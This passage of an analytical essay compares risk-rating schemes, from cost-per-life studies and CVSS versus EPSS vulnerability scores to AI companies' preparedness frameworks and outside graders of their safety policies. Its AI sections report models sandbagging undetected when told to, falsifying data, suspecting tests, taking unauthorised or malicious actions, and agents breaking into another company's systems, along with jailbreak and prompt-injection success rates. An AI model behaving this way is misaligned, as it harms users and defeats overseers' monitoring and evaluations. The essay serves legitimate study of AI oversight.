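A list of the worst risks doesn't show how much a given sum would reduce them, and a list of available solutions may not show whether the harm is large enough to matter. Someone who had both pieces of information would not need to choose between the lists.

Ashford's argument is harder to answer because it implies that a solution's cost can change. If a strict rule leads companies to invent a cheaper process, an estimate based on today's technology will undervalue the rule. An estimate of marginal risk reduction can include this effect in principle, but someone would have to predict the invention.

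Robert Bullard, a sociologist who studies environmental justice, objected that national rankings can hide dangers concentrated in poor and minority communities. Choosing between ranks, colours and numbers cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whose losses should count and by how much.

### What the same money could have bought

Some researchers compared solutions directly instead of ranking problems first. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 measures. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8m for controlling toxic substances.

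In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, Tengs and Graham (1996) examined how this variation affected the number of deaths prevented in the United States. They had enough information on 185 measures to estimate what each one cost, how many deaths it prevented and how widely the country had adopted it. Together, the measures cost $21.4bn a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths. They calculated that the best possible allocation of the same money would prevent about 60,200 more, roughly doubling the total and reducing the average cost of preventing a death from about $377,000 to about $183,000.

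In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected to how opponents of regulation had used these figures as proof that environmental rules wasted money that could have saved lives. She found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the study had never taken effect, so they could not have taken money from anything else. The government had already rejected many of the least cost-effective measures on the list.

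Moving money between the other measures could still bring a gain, but the estimated gain is an upper limit. The analysis counted deaths but not non-fatal illness or ecological damage, which makes environmental rules look worse. It also treated all the money as a single budget. When a factory buys a filter to comply with a rule, repealing the rule doesn't send that money to a clinic. A company dividing its own safety budget can move money much more freely than the United States could.

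The study provides little evidence about whether ranks or colours mislead people, because the agencies and hospitals had no shared score to misread. Each worked under its own laws, some of which didn't allow it to consider cost. The study is better evidence that large gains can go unnoticed when nobody compares purchases on a common scale.

### Two scores for software flaws

Software security provides a more direct test. Researchers and software makers publish tens of thousands of new security flaws every year. Companies can usually fix a flaw by installing an update, but they can't keep up with the number of flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which a typical company fixed only about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month.

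Many companies decide which software flaws to fix using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Assessors answer standard questions, such as whether an attacker would need a user's login details and what damage a successful attack could do. A formula turns the answers into a score.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model updates the estimate daily, using information such as the flaw's age, the software's maker and whether anyone has published attack code. Both systems come from FIRST, an international association of security teams.

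Jacobs and colleagues, who helped develop EPSS, use two measures to compare rules for choosing which software flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. They also consider effort, the share of all published flaws that the rule selects.

The latest evaluation with figures for all three is Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which accompanied the release of version 4 in March 2025. It covered about 239,000 flaws and recorded attacks over 30 days:

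| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores until coverage is similar | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

The first rule selects about 121,000 flaws and the second about 14,000. The gains in effort and efficiency are the same result, because a rule that catches the same attacks with about an eighth of the fixes must be about eight times as efficient.

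Jacobs and colleagues compared CVSS with version 3 of EPSS, using attacks from December 2022. When each rule selected about 15% of all flaws, CVSS covered 33.5% of the exploited ones and EPSS covered 90.4%. Random selection would have covered about 15%, so the CVSS severity score was useful, but far less so than the EPSS probability.

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a sharp increase in published flaws, while the number with confirmed attacks or an EPSS score above 10% has stayed largely flat. A company that decides what to fix based on severity alone, fixing everything above a cut-off, will therefore probably have more work each year without stopping many more attacks.

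EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on June 15, 2026. In Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the developers report that the model's score for ranking exploited flaws above others rose from 0.514 to 0.633, out of a possible 1. The announcement has no new figures for coverage, efficiency or effort.

### An independent test with a fixed budget

All of these evaluations come from people who build EPSS. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran an independent test of version 4 in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and used each system to select 5% of the flaws. They then counted how many of the selected flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws in the next 180 days. They left out flaws that were already in the catalogue.

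| Flaws published | Later added to the catalogue | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS | Caught by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| January 1 to March 31, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

EPSS did much better on the 40 flaws from 2025 but slightly worse on the 11 from early 2026. The 2026 result depends on very few cases, and EPSS caught only one fewer flaw than the other system. A random choice would have caught about two of the 40 and fewer than one of the 11.

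EPSS's coverage of 40% on the 2025 flaws is far below the 75% to 90% in the developers' evaluations, probably largely because the evaluations tested different predictions. The developers counted every flaw that anyone tried to exploit in a given month, including old ones that attackers had used for years, whose continued use is easy to predict from past attacks. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested whether EPSS could predict which recent flaws would join the catalogue for the first time.

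Their test also shows how range compression affects selection when only a limited number of flaws can be chosen. In the 2025 group, the limit for CVSS was 1,919 flaws. Only 241 scored above 9.8, and another 3,743 scored exactly 9.8, so the score couldn't determine which of those filled the remaining 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the ties by taking the earliest published flaws first. Other tie-breaking rules would have caught from three to nine of the 40 exploited flaws. For early 2026, the range was one to five of the 11, so a different rule could have put EPSS ahead.

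The results also depended on who supplied the severity score. The US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes its own CVSS scores alongside scores from software makers and others. When Martinuz and Ceravolo removed the scores from outside providers, CVSS caught only one of the 40 exploited flaws in the first group and none of the 11 in the second.

A week after one flaw was published, it had a score of 9.9 from an outside provider, high enough to be selected under CVSS. By day 30 the database had added its own score of 8.8. The researchers gave the database's scores priority, so the flaw was no longer selected. Over the same period, its EPSS probability rose from 3.5% to 63.8%. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue less than three months after publication.

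### Objections to EPSS

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, checked the EPSS scores of 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue at the start of each month before CISA listed them. Only 19.9% of the flaws had ever reached a score of 50%, and 22.4% had no score at all. They concluded that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of exploitation.

The missing scores are a serious limitation, because EPSS can't help with a flaw that attackers use before anyone has published it. The low scores are weaker evidence against EPSS. Suppose 100,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation and 500 flaws each have a 90% chance. If these probabilities are exactly right, attackers will exploit about 1,000 flaws from the first group and 450 from the second, so most exploited flaws will have had a score of 1%. A budget holder also doesn't need scores above 50%, since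 a cut-off of 8.8% covered 82% of exploited flaws in the evaluation of version 3.

Koscinski and colleagues also found that CVSS more consistently gave high scores to exploited flaws, but CVSS gives high scores to many flaws. In their sample of 600 Microsoft flaws, a list of the top 20 by CVSS grew to 198 once they included ties.

Other objections concern what EPSS counts as exploitation. CERT/CC (2022), a US security centre whose staff had helped develop a rival method, examined version 2. That version's data came from network sensors that recognise attacks by matching known patterns, and only about 10% of published flaws had such a pattern. The sensors' owners probably served mostly ordinary offices, so the scores could be much less accurate for hospitals or factories. CERT/CC also objected that almost nobody outside the small development team could inspect the code or data.

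Version 4 partly addresses the first problem by adding data on malware and attacks on individual computers. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) still objects that outsiders don't know exactly what goes into the score. It also objects that the data favour flaws that security tools commonly detect.

The developers' evaluations have the same gaps because the developers train and test the model on the same kind of data. If the sensors don't detect attacks on a type of medical device, the model will give that device's flaws low scores, and the evaluation will count those scores as correct. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors miss some attacks. They also count every attempt as exploitation, even if it fails or comes from a researcher.

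Even a probability can change in meaning when the model that produces it is updated. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post comparing effort and coverage, explains that the new malware data in version 4 changed how many flaws score above a given cut-off. A company with a rule such as "fix everything above 10%" could therefore see its workload change overnight, although its software and its attackers had not changed.

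### Separating the format from the information

EPSS and CVSS differ in the information they contain as well as in their format, so the better results for EPSS may not be due to its use of probabilities. EPSS uses daily evidence about attacks, while the CVSS base scores in these tests describe the flaw itself and aren't meant to predict whether anyone will exploit it. CERT/CC notes that the people responsible for CVSS advise against ranking flaws by base score alone.

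In the test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, EPSS caught 11 more of the 2025 flaws than CVSS did. The format of CVSS, with its coarse steps at the cut-off, accounts for at most four of the 11, because the best possible tie-breaking would have raised the CVSS total from five to nine. At least seven came from differences in what the two scores measure and the data behind them.

Researchers could test the effect of the format by sorting the EPSS probabilities into low, medium and high bands and comparing the bands with the original probabilities, using the same budget for fixes. Both versions would come from the same estimates, so any drop in the number of exploited flaws fixed would come from the bands. The size of the drop would probably depend on the budget. The bands would do almost no harm if the high band contained about as many flaws as a company could fix, but if it contained ten times as many,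 the company would have to choose among them without knowing which were more likely to be exploited.

EPSS still leaves out much of what a spending decision depends on. It doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do, so a flaw in a payroll system can have the same score as one in a meeting-room display. It also omits the cost of the fix, and CERT/CC knew of no good public system for estimating that.

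These omissions matter less for software updates than elsewhere. An update usually removes nearly all the risk from the flaw it fixes, and many updates cost roughly the same to install, so ranking flaws by the size of the risk comes close to ranking them by how much risk the next dollar would remove. AI safety controls are harder to rank because the same sum can cut one risk by a far larger fraction than another, as in the invented example of four AI risks.

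## How AI companies rate their models and safeguards

AI companies publish ratings of their own models, and the ratings affect how much the companies spend on safeguards and where. OpenAI's ratings are worth following closely because the company has used three formats since 2023 and explained most of the changes. Over the course of these changes, it stopped assigning a level to the risk that remains after safeguards, which is the risk a safety budget is supposed to reduce.

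### The 2023 scorecard

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned a scorecard for four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy (a model's ability to act and sustain itself without people). OpenAI would rate each risk low, medium, high or critical, using a written definition of each level. Cybersecurity risk was medium if a model made attackers much more productive at key tasks, for instance by more than doubling their speed. It was critical if the model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, in any software, without human help.

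Every category had one level before mitigation and another after it, roughly corresponding to inherent and residual risk. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on two versions of a model, one tuned to be as dangerous as possible and one with its safety measures in place. It described the post-mitigation level as a way to track the "net output" of its work on capabilities and safety.

The company could release a model only if its after-mitigation level was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that level was high or below. If a model was high for biological weapons before mitigation, the safeguards had to bring it down to medium for it to be released. At medium, a model could give meaningful help to existing experts but not to people with only basic training.

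The two levels were still a poor guide to spending on safeguards. A fall from high to medium shows that the safeguards lowered the assessed risk, but not by how much, because the scale is ordinal. The scorecard also gave a single after-mitigation level for all the safeguards together, so a manager could not have learned from it which ones lowered the risk. OpenAI described the boundaries from medium upwards as speculative.

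### Why OpenAI dropped two levels and the second test

OpenAI's 2025 framework removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in the company's operations, and made High and Critical thresholds for a model's capabilities. The announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties each threshold to a commitment. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs sufficient safeguards during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

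OpenAI also split its reporting into a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The first, the successor to the scorecard, covers whether a model has crossed a threshold. The second lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk is left. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

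OpenAI stopped repeating its capability tests on the safeguarded model, calling this a "flawed approach". It didn't explain the flaw, but a result in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates one. The model correctly answered 63% of a set of questions about making biological threats, or 90% if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI's warning line is 80%, so whether the model crosses it depends on how refusals are counted.

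The model's refusals in a test don't show how often it would refuse a person who kept trying, so it would be rash to treat 63% as the level of risk after mitigation. A repeated test also doesn't measure any safeguards outside the model, such as closing accounts or checking customers' identities.

OpenAI had good reason to drop the second test, but doing so also removed the after-mitigation level. For released models, losing the level itself mattered little. The old rule allowed release only if a model was rated low or medium after mitigation, so the published level could sort released models into at most two groups.

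Losing the written target matters more. Under the old rule, an outsider could compare the evidence on a released model with the definition of medium. The new rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't define how low the remaining risk must be.

The judgement is also partly relative, because OpenAI's advisory group considers, among other things, the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on those models. Safeguards judged insufficient one year could therefore be judged sufficient the next, even if OpenAI's model could do just as much harm.

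Safeguards are rated either sufficient or insufficient, so those that barely pass get the same rating as those that leave a tenth as much risk. OpenAI's internal process is more detailed. For each safeguard, staff are supposed to choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold it has to meet. Those measurements would help someone dividing a budget far more than the final verdict does, but OpenAI publishes only a summary of the Safeguards Report.

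### Three tiers and the European rules

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has three tiers for each kind of risk it covers except harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its methods for that risk too undeveloped. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and weapons closely follow the High and Critical thresholds.

Tier 1 restores a very broad bottom level. In cybersecurity, it ranges from models that offer no more help than public sources to models that give real technical help to people carrying out attacks with known methods.

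| OpenAI document | What gets a level | Levels | How OpenAI rates what the safeguards achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Risk, before and after mitigation | Low, medium, high, critical | By the after-mitigation level |
| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Capability | High, Critical | Sufficient or not |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Mostly capability | Tiers 1 to 3 | Remaining risk acceptable or not |

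OpenAI's "risk tiers" mostly describe what a model can do. The company says it also estimates the probability and severity of harm in the three categories that have tiers, but readers can't infer either estimate from a model's tier.

The two current frameworks also define severe harm differently. The governance framework covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1bn in losses, so a $5bn cyberattack would meet its definition but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

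The EU's code of practice encourages this format by asking companies to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, though they may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to misbehave or an estimate of the risk. Companies also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm separately, in any of the forms that Ziosi and colleagues list. A company can therefore comply with a word such as "moderate", which can't be used to calculate marginal risk reduction, or with a probability distribution, which could be very useful for that calculation.

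The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. This is sensible because a scale can't be used to track further danger once a model has reached the top tier. OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyberattacks has practically the same definition as its Critical threshold, which GPT-6 Astra has met. On a plain reading of the code, OpenAI now needs a fourth tier.

### What the Critical rating made OpenAI do

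The best defence of the companies' levels is that they are meant to trigger action, not to divide a budget. OpenAI has said it wrote its framework to help it recognise growing capabilities and plan its response. The release of GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that a crude level can serve this purpose.

On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It was already pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it had begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

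The company confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, which it now judged sufficient. It released Astra two days later.

The rating was only one cause. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but the incident led to many of the same kinds of controls, so it is hard to tell how much the rating added.

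OpenAI also had some freedom in how it responded. Under the 2025 framework, it was supposed to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It paused the work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest. OpenAI could argue that it was specifying those safeguards at the time, but the case shows that even when the trigger is clear, a company has a lot of room for judgement.

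A trigger doesn't need a precise scale to be useful, just as a smoke alarm doesn't need to measure the fire. It also makes sense to choose the higher rating when the evidence is unclear, as OpenAI did in August.

Rounding up makes the levels less precise, though. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. The model passed the warning line on three of four tests, and two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. Another model could get the same rating because it had clearly shown that it could help a novice make a weapon.

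Whatever its purpose, a trigger also affects how a company allocates resources. OpenAI now monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever outside customers use it with tools, which the company says takes significant computing power. Spending on a risk only until its safeguards are sufficient is a budget rule, and it can conflict with directing resources to where they would reduce risk most.

If the company with four AI risks judges its safeguards insufficient only for D (harmful action by internal AI agents), it spends its next $1m on D, although the same sum would remove twice as much expected loss if spent on B (cyber misuse). If it judges its safeguards sufficient for all four risks, it can't use those verdicts to decide where to spend the next $1m.

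Some companies would willingly accept the first result, because a minimum standard for catastrophic risks is one way to give catastrophes extra weight. But a company that uses levels as its minimum standard still needs another way to decide how to spend any remaining money.

### Half as many serious flags

OpenAI makes its formal decisions mainly by level, but its public case for Astra relies mostly on comparison with an older model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven main points about the release, and five of them compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of these comparisons favour Astra. In the fifth, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful to people and monitoring software for telling whether the model is misbehaving.

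In one of the favourable comparisons, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the other model in a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had both models produce the next turn, while another AI model simulated the results of any tools they used. A monitor then rated each turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

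Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4. Both models faced the same tasks, so easier tasks can't explain the difference. The counts are small, however. If the flags are independent, sampling error alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The absolute rates, which OpenAI gives in the system card but not in the overview, make the comparison more informative. Astra's rate was 0.063%, or about 630 serious flags per million tasks of this kind, compared with about 1,350 for the older model. "Half as many" would also describe 6 and 13 per million, or 63,000 and 135,000.

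Even the absolute rate is only one part of the risk. The expected yearly loss from such behaviour is the number of tasks, multiplied by the share that go seriously wrong, multiplied by the average damage when they do. Astra's share is lower by a factor of about 2.1, so the total risk still rises if either the number of tasks or the average damage grows by more than that factor. A 50% increase in both would also raise it.

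Nobody has measured the average damage, but Astra's ability to cause it has clearly grown. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran the first two tests in this table:

| Cybersecurity test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench: software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
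| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code, in four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

These are not measurements of damage, and most of the flagged behaviour came from a model being too eager to finish its task and had little to do with hacking. But half as many flags means half as much risk only if the damage per mistake stayed the same, and the table makes that unsafe to assume.

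The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relied partly on the models' written reasoning and Astra's is less revealing. The reported counts would be the same if both models had misbehaved 73 times and the monitor had caught every case from the older model but only 47% of Astra's. There is no evidence that the gap in detection was this large. OpenAI thinks many kinds of highly destructive behaviour would be obvious from a model's actions alone, and it found that Astra's worst monitoring results came mostly when the model had been told to avoid detection.

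Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, although the exclusion can't account for suspicions that a model didn't write down.

Other evaluators drew weaker conclusions from their own tests. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for the older model. But in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, its output included suspicions that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suggests that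 some of the apparent improvements could be warning signs.

OpenAI itself says that the simulation is better evidence about the model's use inside the company than about its safety with outside customers.

### Tests built from an older model's failures

A comparison can also exaggerate progress because of how the testers chose the requests. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of requests, and their mistakes are unrelated. If someone builds a test only from requests that the first model mishandled, the first model will fail all of it and the second will fail about 10%. The second model will look ten times as safe, although the two are equally safe.

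Several of OpenAI's tests have this problem to some degree. One used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to provide help it should refuse. AI attackers had written them with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models. On the most severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and Astra refused 98.2%. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score low because of how the prompts were produced. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. This shows that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the older model's disadvantage.

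SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested each model with safeguards in place, using its own set of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%. The share that got some substantive answer therefore fell from 33.8% to 17.1%. This improvement is far smaller, though the tests differ in other ways too. The stricter safeguards also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1% to 4.7%.

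The size of an improvement also depends on how many attempts the test allows. Prompt injection means hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's test, single prompt injection attempts succeeded 3.77% of the time against the older model and 0.21% of the time against Astra, an eighteenfold drop. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold drop. Gray Swan's estimate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

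### What the same safeguard adds to a better model

The most useful figures for a spending decision are in a less prominent part of the system card. OpenAI tested its models on realistic office tasks, such as sending emails and managing projects, where vague instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells an agent when to stop and get the user's approval. The table gives the share of tasks with a bad outcome:

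| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented a bad outcome in 10.8% of the older model's tasks but only 0.4% of Astra's, a 27-fold difference. The rate fell because Astra already avoided most of the mistakes the instructions were meant to prevent, not because the instructions had become worse. Layered controls overlap in the same way, which makes it misleading to score them one at a time.

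Rating the policy "effective" would be fair in both cases but would hide the difference between them. A relative score for the models would also hide it, because "Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol" does not show that the policy now adds little overall, although it still cut the rate of unauthorised transactions by more than a third.

These tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how often things go wrong in ordinary use. They also leave out the policy's drawbacks, such as the time users spend approving actions. But they are the right kind of measure because they show how much harm a safeguard prevents on top of everything else already in place.

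The UK AI Security Institute made a similar comparison. It put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Clarifying the rules took almost no effort and cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%.

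That is a greater benefit than most safeguards could offer, if it holds outside a simulation. It may not hold, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behavior.

### Models that share a level

OpenAI has since given GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating for cybersecurity as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated High, as are GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that OpenAI released after Astra. The rating distinguishes the models in six of the ten possible pairs, but it doesn't distinguish the two Critical models from each other or any of the three High models from one another.

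Like the top band of many risk matrices, Critical has no upper limit. OpenAI reports that Astra, without expert guidance, took 29 hours to break into a widely used web browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. A model that could do the same in ten minutes would also be rated Critical.

Models within the level can differ widely. Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. A later model that solved all seven would be much more dangerous but have the same rating. Success rates and costs on a fixed set of tests would show the difference, at least until the tests became too easy. Astra has already scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, perhaps partly because it had seen some of the flaws before.

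This is a problem even if levels are only meant to trigger action. Once a model is rated Critical, its successors can't cross another threshold in that category, so any stricter safeguards depend on the Safety Advisory Group's judgement rather than a change of level.

OpenAI gave its High models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same ratings as their predecessors and, on that basis, the same set of safeguards. These may well have been enough, as GPT-6 Sol received 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar simulation. But the rating alone could not have shown whether a new model needed more protection than its predecessor.

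The ratings also depend on models doing their best in tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, OpenAI's monitors often failed to detect this. The company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried it. Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't suggest that Astra's own ratings are too low, but it does make a rating just below a threshold less reassuring than one that is too high.

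### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, assigns levels to a model's capabilities but only judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The framework it published in September 2025 defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For the safeguards, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body decides whether that case is adequate.

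Anthropic originally assigned levels to safeguards. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that reached a capability threshold needed protections that met a numbered AI Safety Level, a name based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. These levels set requirements but didn't measure how much harm the protections prevented, so two companies could both meet the third level and be left with very different risks.

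Anthropic now also rates the risk itself, which a capability level does not measure. This rating is closer to OpenAI's abandoned after-mitigation level. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by its model Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. But "low" could mean a low probability of harm or a low expected loss, and the two can be very different. In the invented example, Risk D is unlikely in any given year but has the largest expected loss.

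The framework that xAI published in August 2025 set numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether a model's statements contradict what it treats as true.

An answer rate has a true zero and applies to a model together with its safeguards, so it is the right kind of measure for an improvement. Its meaning still depends on how skilful the test requests are and how often people can try. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give someone a better than even chance of getting at least one answer.

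Using the limit as a release rule also hides improvements, much as the tenfold rule does in layer of protection analysis. A model that answers 4.9% of restricted requests and one that answers 0.5% both pass.

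## How outside graders score AI companies

AI companies rate themselves on scales they write, so several outside groups have begun to grade them all against the same standard. Most of these groups work from published documents, which makes their scores depend heavily on what a company has promised or disclosed, and this may differ from what it does.

### From a sentence to a percentage

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and considered only what was in the frameworks.

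The criteria fall into four groups, each worth 25% of the total: identifying risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they judged more important.

A framework gets one of seven scores on each criterion. It scores 0% if it doesn't mention the practice, 10% if it barely mentions it, 25% for sparse details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for excellent treatment, and 100% for exemplary treatment. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a hedged one ("we may consider").

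One criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. Meta's framework lists outcomes that the company must strive to prevent, such as "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". Meta scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies. Google DeepMind scored 10%, because its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

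This criterion makes up a third of the score for defining a risk tolerance. That score makes up 80% of the score for setting a risk tolerance, which makes up 35% of the risk analysis group, and the group makes up 25% of the total. The criterion is worth 1/3 × 80% × 35% × 25%, or about 2.3% of the total. Meta's score of 75% on it contributes about 1.75 percentage points to its overall score of 21%.

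Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. It would reach 75% in governance but 39% in risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from industries such as banking, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

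All twelve companies scored zero on the criterion closest to expected loss, which is whether they state the risk they accept as a severity multiplied by a probability. The researchers also gave xAI 0% for numerical limits on its safeguards against misuse. This score is hard to reconcile with xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, unless the researchers counted the rule under another criterion.

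### Changing the weights

The next table shows some of the totals, recalculated from the published group scores. Each of the last four columns gives one group 40% of the weight and the others 20% each.

| Company | Equal weights | 40% identifying | 40% analysing | 40% treating | 40% governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
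| G42 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 18.8 |
| xAI | 16.0 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic in two of the four alternatives, and Google DeepMind overtakes Meta in one. Among all twelve companies, xAI moves between sixth and ninth place. But Anthropic and OpenAI stay well ahead of the rest, G42 (a technology company in the United Arab Emirates) stays third, and Cohere stays last. The table is therefore fairly reliable for large differences between companies, but not for which company comes first.

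Adopting a single practice could also change which company ranks first. G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee of senior managers, and OpenAI scored 0%. Adding a similar committee would raise OpenAI's total by about 1.4 points, more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. But it might reduce risk very little, because OpenAI already has its Safety Advisory Group, which earned 90% on a separate criterion. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

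### What ten points are worth

A company can gain exactly ten points on a criterion only by going from not mentioning a practice to barely mentioning it, or from an excellent treatment to an exemplary one. There is no reason to think that both changes reduce risk by the same amount. The seven scores are ordered labels, but averaging them treats the gaps between them as measured amounts, much as English hospitals do when they multiply row and column numbers.

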